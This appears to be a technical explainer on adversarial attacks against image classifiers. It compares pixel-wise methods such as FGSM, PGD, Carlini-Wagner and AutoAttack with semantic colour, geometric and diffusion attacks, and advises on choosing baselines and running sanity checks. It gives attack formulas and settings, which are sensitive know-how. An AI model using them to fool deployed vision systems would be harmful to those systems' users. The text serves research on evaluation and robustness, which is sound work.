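# Standard adversarial attacks as baselines for evaluating semantic adversarial attacks

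## What pixel-wise and semantic attacks are, and what a baseline is for

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still gets it right. There are two broad ways to make one for an image classifier, a program that gives a picture a label such as "dog" or "ship". A pixel-wise attack computes a separate change for every pixel and usually keeps those changes under a numerical limit. A semantic attack changes something a person could name, such as the colour of a wall, the angle of the picture or the hair in a portrait, without limiting how much individual pixels change. Many papers call this an "unrestricted" attack. Researchers who propose a new semantic attack usually justify it by comparing it with baselines, which are older attacks they run under stated conditions for this purpose.

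### One image and one classifier

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It is a photograph of a panda, altered to fool GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the classes of the ImageNet collection. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the figure, in which GoogLeNet classifies the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference between them. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then changed the value by 0.007 in that direction, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. They named this procedure the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

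Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why such small changes can fool a model is mostly arithmetic. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, and each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by ε × m × n. This shift grows with n, so it can be large for a photograph, which has many pixels, even when ε is small. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur.

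The limit ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, and a norm measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm measures the overall energy of the change, and the L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. A pixel-wise attacker searches all images within distance ε of the original for the one that most increases the model's error. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) set the budget at 16/255 in the L-infinity norm, which they describe as common practice. Each colour channel of each pixel can change by at most 16 of its 255 brightness levels. This is roughly sixteen times the step in the panda picture, so two attacks in the same norm can differ greatly in visibility.

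A small norm is only a proxy for visual similarity. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) explains that it came to be used because nobody could define visual similarity precisely, and images that are close in a norm do look alike. But images that look alike can be far apart in the norm. Semantic attacks exploit this, for example by rotating a photograph a few degrees, which may change its pixel values a lot even though it looks much the same to a person.

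### Access, aim and the success rate

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters and gradients of the victim model, the model the image must fool; in a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. Wang and colleagues divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the victim for scores, can query it only for labels, or cannot query it at all. An attacker who cannot query the victim makes the image on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and relies on transferability, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool another. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one.

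The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial images that the model misclassifies, but papers calculate it differently. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports results on a standard set of 1,000 images and includes a row for the unaltered images. The nine classifiers in that table misclassified between 5.8% and 19.2% of the unaltered images, so an attack that changed nothing would have had those success rates. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) counts an attack as successful if the classifier's prediction differs from its prediction on the clean image, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The two papers' success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

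### The families of semantic attack

Colour attacks are the oldest branch still in regular use as baselines. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced the simplest of them, which later papers abbreviate as SAE. It converts the picture from red, green and blue into hue, saturation and value (roughly, which colour, how vivid, how bright), then adds the same random number to every pixel's hue and a second random number to every pixel's saturation. It leaves the value alone, which preserves the pattern of light and dark that carries the shapes, so the object stays recognisable. The attack needs only the classifier's predicted label, and it draws two new numbers until that label changes, for up to 1,000 trials. The permitted range of saturation shifts widens with each trial so that milder edits come first.

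Hosseini and Poovendran tested SAE on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack reduced a VGG16 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, and succeeded on the first trial for more than 14% of the images. A targeted version succeeded on 35.4% of the images that the network had classified correctly, a reasonably good result for a search over two numbers.

SAE treats a face and a curtain alike, and Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues objected that it often produces unnatural colours. Their attack, ColorFool, first divides the picture into regions. It leaves people unchanged, recolours sky, water and vegetation only within ranges that viewers accept as natural, and can give everything else any colour. Natural Color Fool, by Yuan and colleagues, replaces these hand-picked ranges with a library of colour distributions from real photographs, twenty for each type of object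 or surface. It tries combinations on a surrogate model, keeps the most damaging one and fine-tunes it with the surrogate's gradients.

Geometric attacks move pixels instead of recolouring them. Engstrom and colleagues tried a grid of 775 combinations of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width or height. This cut the accuracy of standard networks from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Following the gradient works well for pixel-wise attacks, but it did much worse than the grid search because the error has many local maxima as the angle and shift vary. A poor search method can therefore make a semantic attack look weaker than it is. Other geometric attacks bend the image locally, and a related family alters texture or style.

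Attribute editing needs an image generator that can change one named property at a time. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) start from a portrait and use the generator to produce a second version with, for example, blonde hair instead of black. The attack then blends the two versions' feature maps inside the generator, adjusting the blend at each position until a face-recognition model identifies the person as someone else. The result resembles both portraits because it lies between them. The paper uses 17 attributes, mainly hair colours and facial expressions.

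The newest family of attacks edits images in the latent space of a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Many such models work on a compressed code for the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The attacker runs the generator backwards to find the noisy latent from which it would rebuild the original picture. The attacker then nudges that latent to increase a surrogate classifier's error, lets the generator turn it back into a picture, and repeats. A slight nudge can change what the picture shows, so Jiang and colleagues first fine-tune the generator on the original picture to preserve its content. According to *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided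 Diffusion Model* (2026), diffusion models had become the main basis for unrestricted attacks by 2026.

### A definition with three conditions

For years papers described these attacks loosely, as images that "look natural" and fool the model. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on human viewers, proposed something stricter. Their definition starts from an original image that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right, and from a transformation that no norm limit on the pixels characterises. The altered image is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

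- People still give it the label that they gave the original.
- The model gives it a different label.
- People do not notice the change beyond a tolerance Δ. The average rating of "how modified does this look?" for altered images may differ from the average for originals by at most Δ.

In their study, Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2 on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The comparison is with the source of the images, not with an ideal photograph, so an altered ImageNet picture may be as blurry and badly lit as the rest of ImageNet. The starting assumption also solves the counting problem in Natural Color Fool's table, since an image that the model already misclassified cannot count as a successful attack. Images generated from scratch fall outside the definition because there is no original to compare them with.

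The imperceptibility condition compares averages, so in practice one tests it on an attack's output as a whole rather than on a single picture. It is also demanding, since six well-known attacks, including SAE and Natural Color Fool, failed it when Fazlija and colleagues tested them on human viewers. It therefore seems more sensible to define semantic attacks by how they change the image, and to treat imperceptibility as a property they may or may not have.

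Some of these attacks do have a norm budget. The diffusion attack of Jiang and colleagues pulls the latent back after every step so that it stays within a fixed distance of the original latent. Fazlija and colleagues still count attacks of this kind as unrestricted, which is reasonable because their definition rules out norm limits on the input, meaning the pixels. A limit on the latent keeps the generator near pictures it can render convincingly, but the output pixels may differ from the original by any amount. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* describes AdvFlow as also searching the latent space of a generator, but then forcing the finished picture back inside a norm limit on the pixels. AdvFlow is therefore a norm-bounded attack by the terms used here, though its search method is unusual.

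The word "semantic" causes confusion because it also appears in "semantic segmentation", the task of labelling every pixel of an image as road, car, sky and so on. An attack on a segmentation model may well be pixel-wise, and most semantic attacks target classifiers. Some semantic attacks do involve segmentation models. ColorFool and Natural Color Fool use one to find the regions they recolour, and Qiu and colleagues also attacked one, by inserting an object into a street scene so that the model missed a pedestrian. The names of the attacks are confusing too. SAE is called "SemanticAdv" in the ColorFool paper and "SemAdv" in SCOOTER, although SemanticAdv is the name Qiu and colleagues gave to their own, quite different attack.

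### Four claims that a baseline can test

Papers differ on what semantic attacks are supposed to do better, and their general statements conflict. *ColorFool* (2019) states that unrestricted attacks generally transfer better than norm-bounded ones. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) states that earlier unrestricted attacks lacked transferability. *IDATA* (2026) again credits unrestricted attacks with stronger transfer and better imperceptibility. Each statement may be true of the particular attacks it was based on. Resolving the conflict requires separating four claims: that the new attack succeeds more often, that it transfers better, that it looks more natural, and that it gets past defences built for pixel changes.

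Showing that one attack has a higher success rate than another requires testing both on the same victim model and the same images, with the same access to the model. It also requires stating how much each attack may alter an image, because a pixel-wise attack will fool nearly any model if it is allowed to change the pixels enough.

A claim about transfer needs different baselines from a claim about white-box strength, because the stronger white-box attack can transfer worse. For their benchmark, Wang and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 images on a ResNet-50 surrogate. The iterative version of FGSM, which takes many small steps, fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of them, against 49.2% for the one-step original. But the one-step attack did better on all seven of the other undefended networks. On VGG-16, for instance, it succeeded on 54.6% of the images, against 36.5% for the iterative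 attack. Semantic attacks can also be much weaker in transfer. In Natural Color Fool's experiments, SAE images made on a ResNet-18 fooled that network 93.4% of the time and eight other networks between 22.2% and 46.9% of the time. These rates again include images that the networks misclassified even without the attack.

The meaning of a margin also depends on which attacks are compared. Yuan and colleagues reported that Natural Color Fool beat earlier attacks by 15.0% to 32.9% on normally trained models, but all five of those attacks manipulate colour. The result is good evidence that Natural Color Fool was the strongest colour attack at the time, but it doesn't show how the method compares with pixel-wise attacks.

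A success rate cannot show that an attack's images look natural. Jiang and colleagues note that an attack can raise its success rate simply by letting the image move further from the original, so the two goals conflict. Supporting a claim of naturalness requires a judgement of the images, preferably by people, and a pixel-wise baseline with a reported budget, because a change of one brightness level looks different from a change of sixteen.

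A claim that an attack beats defences has to be tested on a defended model, and papers usually report those results separately. The abstract of *Content-Based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen et al., 2023) gives average margins of 13.3% to 50.4% on normally trained models and 16.8% to 48.0% against defences. The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. When Hosseini and Poovendran ran SAE on a network trained this way with pixel-wise attacks, its accuracy dropped from 87.3% to 8.4%. They did not run a pixel-wise attack on the same network for comparison, so the experiment shows that the defence fails against colour shifts, but not how much better SAE does than a pixel-wise attack. They also trained a VGG16 network on colour-shifted pictures, which kept 69.1% accuracy under SAE, so an attack that gets past defences against pixel changes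 may still do poorly against a defence designed for it.

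## Running the standard pixel-wise attacks correctly

An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is. If an attack fools a model on 70% of the images within some budget, then at least 70% of them have an adversarial version within that budget, and a better search might find more. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-tested several published defences with a different attack, and one defence's accuracy on attacked images fell from 75% to 0%. A weak baseline similarly distorts a comparison between attacks by making the new attack look better than it is.

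### FGSM

All the attacks below use the model's loss, written L(x, y), which is large when the model gives the correct label y of the image x a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The gradient ∇L(x, y) records how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

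x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range to the nearest valid value. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

FGSM's only setting is ε, and the attack takes one backward pass through the network. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that it was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change. It is a poor baseline for targeted attacks. In their tests with randomly chosen target classes on ImageNet, FGSM reached the target on 2% of the images at any ε, compared with 99% for its iterative version.

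A larger ε doesn't reliably make FGSM stronger either. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ε from 2 to 128 brightness levels. Even the smallest values halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32, and fell to almost zero only as ε approached 128, where the noise makes the images unrecognisable to people too.

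### I-FGSM and PGD

I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method", repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one brightness level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps when ε is 16. They chose this rule of thumb so that a pixel could change by the full ε while keeping the computation manageable.

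Papers on transfer more often fix the number of steps, T, and set α to ε/T. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 for a budget of 16/255. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that T such steps can never exceed ε, so the perturbation doesn't need to be clipped to the budget. Pixel values must still be kept in the valid range. But a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. With ten steps of 1.6, a single reversal leaves the pixel 12.8 levels from where it started instead of 16.

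Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point inside the budget:

x₀ = x + a random number between −ε and ε for each pixel value

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π returns the nearest point that the budget allows. In the L-infinity norm, this is the same as clipping. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a general form that also covers other norms. For L2, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and shrinks the total change to length ε whenever it is longer. Projection is essential in PGD because the random start has already used some of the budget and the step size need not be ε/T.

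The random start lets the attacker run the search several times and keep the most damaging result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at points far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better solutions than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated better solutions might exist. The conjecture gives no assurance where the gradients are uninformative.

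Papers do not always distinguish the basic iterative method (I-FGSM) from PGD. The documentation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a widely used software library, describes its basic iterative method as L-infinity PGD with no random start. A comparison should therefore state the attack's starting point as well as its name. The random start seems to be of little use for transfer. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) benchmarked more than 30 methods and found PGD slightly worse than I-FGSM in most cases.

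The settings in published work vary a good deal. The last column below shows how far a pixel could travel, as a multiple of the budget, if its gradient never changed sign (step size × number of steps / budget).

| Source and use | Budget | Step size | Steps | Possible travel ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 levels | 1 level | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 of the range | 0.01 of the range | 40 | 1.33 |
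| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 8 levels | 2 levels | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8 levels | 2 levels | 20 | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues, transfer | 16 levels | 1.6 levels | 10 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, transfer | 8 levels | 1 level | 100 | 12.5 |

An attack that starts from the original image needs a ratio of at least 1. With a random start, a pixel may start at one edge of the permitted range and need to reach the other, so a ratio of 2 or more is safer. The seven-step attack on CIFAR-10 falls slightly below 2, but Mądry and colleagues used it mainly for training, where speed matters more.

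### MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM

I-FGSM is strong on the surrogate but transfers poorly, and two common modifications try to correct this. MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running total of past gradients that smooths the direction of travel:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

Here g₀ is zero. The L1 norm in the first line is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and dividing by it stops one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient the attack keeps at each step. At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the scaled gradients so far with equal weight. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which introduced the method, reports testing values of μ from 0 to 2 with a budget of 16 and ten steps on an Inception v3 surrogate. Success against each of three other networks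 peaked at around μ = 1.0, which has become the usual setting. Wang and colleagues build most of the more elaborate transfer attacks in their benchmark on MI-FGSM by default. Few people would choose I-FGSM for transfer, so beating it alone shows little about how well a semantic attack transfers.

DI-FGSM (also written DI²-FGSM) varies the input. Before each gradient calculation it applies a random transformation D, which, with a set probability, resizes the picture by a random amount and pads it out at a random position:

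xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(D(xₜ), y)))

The attack backpropagates the gradient through D to the original pixels and outputs the untransformed adversarial image. Li and colleagues group this with other forms of input augmentation, which are meant to find perturbations that still work after the image is shifted or resized. Such perturbations depend less on the details of one surrogate. Momentum is easy to add by using the gradient through D in the MI-FGSM update rule.

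Some augmentation methods average the gradients of several altered copies of the image at every step, which multiplies the computation. Li and colleagues made only one copy per step to limit this, and Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report the amount of computation used. An attack with ten steps and five copies per step takes fifty gradient calculations, so saying it has the same settings as a plain ten-step attack would be misleading.

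The abbreviation PI-FGSM refers to two different attacks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it means patch-wise iterative FGSM, which takes enlarged steps and passes the part of a pixel's change that exceeds the budget to the surrounding pixels. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, it means pre-gradient guided momentum I-FGSM, an attack related to MI-FGSM that looks ahead along the previous step's gradient before calculating the next one. Copying a PI-FGSM score from one benchmark into a table based on the other would therefore compare unrelated methods.

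### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It works with logits, the raw class scores that a network calculates before converting them into probabilities. Let m(x′) be the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class. This margin is positive until the attack succeeds. The L2 version of the attack, the one most papers use, minimises

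‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(m(x′), −κ)

The first term is the squared distance from the original, and the second is a penalty for not reaching the target class. The constant c sets the balance between them. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. They therefore search for the best c for each image, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps per round. This can take 200,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with ten for a typical I-FGSM attack. Shorter runs are often adequate, since in 92% of cases the optimiser came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps or fewer.

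The attack must also keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step can interfere with an optimiser that uses momentum, so Carlini and Wagner write the image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image.

Their choice of a margin instead of cross-entropy made a large difference. They tried seven penalty functions, and the best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst, cross-entropy, which had been the most popular choice in earlier work. They explain that the gradient of the probabilities is tiny near the original image and grows exponentially as the altered image moves away from it, so no single value of c works for the whole search.

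The confidence parameter κ determines when the penalty stops falling. At κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used for their main results, it stops once the target class's logit equals that of its closest rival. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until the target leads by κ, and they recommend these high-confidence images for testing transfer. But the scale of the logits depends on the model. In one ordinary network they measured, the logits had an average total size of 5.8, while in a version trained with defensive distillation, a defence against adversarial attacks, the average was 482. A κ of 50 would therefore be extreme for the first network and modest for the second.

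"CW" in a results table can also refer to an attack that optimises Carlini and Wagner's loss function with PGD inside a fixed budget. Mądry and colleagues used the label this way, and used "CW+" for the same attack with κ = 50. This attack is sensible, but it is closer to PGD than to Carlini and Wagner's original method.

### Using up a budget or seeking the smallest change

FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM all raise the loss as far as they can within a fixed perturbation budget ε. The original Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that succeeds, as does the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). The natural summary of a fixed-budget attack is its success rate at ε, while for a smallest-change attack it is the average size of the changes. Carlini and Wagner counted any image that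 reached the target class as a success, however large the change, so their 100% success rates are not comparable with PGD's success rate at ε = 8/255.

There are two ways to compare smallest-change attacks with fixed-budget attacks. One is to compute the share of images on which the smallest-change attack succeeded with a change of at most ε. The other is to run the fixed-budget attack at many values of ε and record the smallest one that works for each image, as Carlini and Wagner did for FGSM and I-FGSM.

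The difference also affects transfer. Suppose two linear models take the same three inputs, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) in the surrogate and (1.8, −1.2, 0.7) in the victim. Both classify the original correctly with a margin of 0.3. Changing the inputs shifts each model's margin by the sum of each change times its weight, and a model misclassifies the input once its margin drops below zero.

The smallest L2 change that reaches the surrogate's boundary points in the opposite direction to its weight vector. Its length is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.3 / 2.291 = 0.131, so the change is (−0.114, 0.057, −0.029). This reduces the surrogate's margin to exactly zero. The same change lowers the victim's margin by 0.294, leaving 0.006, so the victim still classifies the input correctly.

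FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves each input by 0.1 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, so the perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Goodfellow and colleagues showed that this is the most damaging change the budget allows for a linear model. It lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 on the surrogate and 0.1 × 3.7 = 0.37 on the victim. The margins become −0.05 and −0.07, so both models misclassify the example.

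However, FGSM's change is larger in L2, so the example does not yet show whether direction or distance made the difference. The last two rows of this table separate the two effects.

| Change | L2 length | Surrogate margin | Victim margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 change | 0.131 | 0 | 0.006 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.173 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| L2 change continued to κ = 0.05 | 0.153 | −0.05 | −0.043 |
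| L2 change stretched to FGSM's length | 0.173 | −0.097 | −0.089 |

At equal length, the L2 change damages both models more than the FGSM change does. The smallest change failed to transfer because it stopped at the surrogate's boundary, and a κ of only 0.006 would have been enough to cross the victim's. A transfer test that runs the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 is therefore very weak evidence of how well pixel-wise attacks transfer. In real networks, however, overshooting the boundary doesn't guarantee transfer, as the poor transfer of I-FGSM shows.

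Semantic attacks also have stopping rules. SAE, the hue-and-saturation attack, stops at the first colour shift that changes the surrogate's label, so many of its images probably lie just past the decision boundary. Natural Color Fool instead searches for the most damaging colours. When a paper compares the transfer of SAE and full-budget PGD, part of the gap may come from SAE's stopping rule. One could check this by running all of SAE's trials and keeping the shift with the highest surrogate loss.

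### AutoAttack

With so many settings, a researcher can easily run a weak attack, deliberately or not. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes most of the choices by fixing a set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a margin-type loss aimed at particular wrong classes. The third is FAB. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes, keeping those that help. The attacks run one after another with standard settings, and the model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail.

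Combining the attacks is useful because they fail in different circumstances. A model with useless gradients may stop the PGD versions but not Square Attack. FAB also has its own restart method, which picks a random point half as far from the original as the best adversarial example so far, so later searches concentrate closer to the original.

AutoAttack is meant for white-box testing, and it is a suitable baseline for claims that a semantic attack succeeds on a robust model where pixel-wise attacks fail. It adds little on an undefended model, since ordinary PGD already fools the model on nearly every image at the usual perturbation budgets. It is also a poor baseline for transfer, because its four attacks only have to fool the target model and nothing in the procedure favors perturbations that also fool other models.

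### Faults that weaken a baseline

With most of the faults below, the code still runs normally and produces plausible numbers. All of them make the success rate wrong, but each has a different symptom.

The simplest fault is running the attack for too few steps. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured accuracies of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% under a 40-step attack from one starting point and 89.3% under a 100-step attack from 20 starting points. The sign of this fault is a success rate that keeps rising when the number of steps doubles.

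A flat curve is not conclusive, though. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a 100-step attack lowered one model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, which looks like convergence. An outside evaluator then lowered it to 52.9% by combining 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts. He used a subset of 1,000 test images, so some of the gap may be sampling error, but its size suggests that the single run missed many adversarial examples.

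Restarts sometimes leave a paper's conclusions intact. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models that use two kinds of attention mechanism. Repeating PGD from three starting points raised the attack's success rates but did not change which kind was more vulnerable. All the models faced the same stronger attack. When a paper compares attacks instead, restarts strengthen only the baseline, so the ranking can easily change.

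A bad step size can do as much harm. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) describes iterative attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to step size, and reports that drawing it at random gave better results than ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with no extra computation. If the steps are too small, the largest pixel change in the finished image falls short of ε, and if they are too large, the loss jumps up and down instead of climbing. At the extreme, a step of 2ε moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one edge of its range or the other each time, so the attack never tries the values in between.

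The budget may also be on the wrong pixel scale. Some programs store brightness from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, and papers mix the conventions. Mądry and colleagues use ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale for MNIST and ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale for CIFAR-10 in one paper. If someone passes 16 to a function that expects values from 0 to 1, the attack can change the picture into anything, so it almost always succeeds and the output looks like coloured noise. If someone passes 16/255 to a function that expects values up to 255, the change is only about a sixteenth of one brightness level, and the success rate is hardly different from the error rate on clean images.

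Omitting input normalisation causes a related problem. Most classifiers are trained on pixel values normalised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the attack code skips this step, the model receives inputs unlike its training data. Its accuracy on clean images drops, and the attack follows the gradients of a misconfigured model. The success rate may look high because the model was already misclassifying images before the attack.

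A subtler version of this mistake is to apply the budget after normalisation. The usual ImageNet preprocessing divides by about 0.225, so a change of 16/255 in normalised units is only about 3.6 brightness levels in the image. Such numbers are easy to misread. In the panda example, the ε of 0.007 would be nearly two levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but Goodfellow and colleagues used GoogLeNet's internal scale, on which it is about one level. It is safest to make normalisation the model's first layer, so that the attack always works on ordinary pixel values.

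Masked gradients are harder to detect because the attack code may be correct. Gradients are masked when they are missing, tiny or misleading, so that an attack cannot follow them even though adversarial examples exist. Carlini and Wagner found that defensive distillation made a network's logits so large that the probabilities of all the wrong classes rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. FGSM perturbs each pixel by the sign of its gradient, so a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged. Their own attack, which works on the logits directly, succeeded on every image.

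Uesato and colleagues used a gradient-free method called SPSA to expose the same problem in other defences. SPSA measures the loss with a small random pattern added to the image and again with the pattern subtracted from it, then uses the difference to estimate which way the loss rises. Averaging the estimates from many patterns gives a usable direction even where the exact gradient is useless. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10% for a defence called PixelDefend, and from 36% to below 1% for one that relied on random transformations.

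A black-box attack that does better than a white-box one is a telltale sign of masking. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes this pattern in networks trained on FGSM images, which resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones. Stable accuracy under more steps and restarts doesn't rule out masking, because a network like the distilled one, which gives a zero gradient from almost every starting point, would also produce stable results. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy under 100 and 1,000 steps of PGD and no loss from restarts, and it takes the restart result as a sign that nothing is masked.

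For models with random components, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* recommends averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Repeated attempts on such a model can exaggerate an attack's success. For example, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* notes that its classifier, which can decline to answer, is likely to reject even a clean image at least once if the image is tested often enough.

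Saving an attacked image can erase the attack's changes, because attacks compute fractional pixel values while ordinary image files store whole brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affects FGSM at a budget of a tenth of the brightness range, but that it matters for their own attack, whose changes are much smaller. They count successes only after rounding, and when rounding makes an attack fail, they repair the image by adjusting one pixel at a time. Dropping the fraction instead of rounding introduces a larger error and lowers every fractional value.

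Wang and colleagues advise saving images as PNG or JPG before testing transfer, because a real attacker would have to send a file. PNG stores pixel values exactly, but JPG compression alters them, which can weaken the attack or push a pixel beyond its budget. If the attack is weakened, its success rate will be lower on the reloaded files than in memory, and a paper should report the rate on the reloaded files.

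### Sanity checks

A few inexpensive tests catch most of these problems before anyone draws a conclusion from the baseline:

- Run the attack with a budget of zero. The success rate should equal the model's error rate on clean images, or zero if the test set contains only images the model gets right. If the clean accuracy is well below the published figure, look for a normalisation error.
- Reload the saved images and measure the largest difference from the originals in brightness levels. It should never exceed ε, and for an L-infinity attack that uses up its budget it should normally equal ε.
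- Replace the gradient signs with random ones and keep the same ε. This should fool far fewer images. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise pushes with and against the model's weights about equally, so its effects largely cancel out.
- Raise the budget on an undefended surrogate. The success of I-FGSM or PGD should approach 100%, as I-FGSM's did on Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 surrogate. FGSM is unsuitable for this check because its success can stay flat over a wide range of budgets.
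- Try a budget of more than half the brightness range. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker could then turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck. They cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, a result that can only mean the attack was too weak.
- Plot the success rate against ε. Every image that a small budget allows is also available under a larger one, so a competent search should not do noticeably worse as the budget grows.
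- Compare attacks whose order is predictable. On the surrogate itself, an iterative attack should beat FGSM, and white-box PGD should beat both a gradient-free attack and images transferred from another model. If the order is reversed, suspect masked gradients or a bad step size.
- Double the steps, then add restarts, and inspect the loss as well as the success rate. The loss of each run should climb and level off, and neither change should raise the success rate by an amount that matters to the comparison.

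## Choosing baselines that match the claim

An attack can pass all of these checks and still be the wrong baseline for a paper's claim. A claim of higher success needs a comparison with a strong white-box attack, and a claim of better transfer needs one with a current transfer attack. A claim about naturalness needs a comparison with a pixel-wise attack whose images look about as altered as the new attack's. A claim about defences needs a comparison with an attack adapted to the defence in question.

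### Success on a known model

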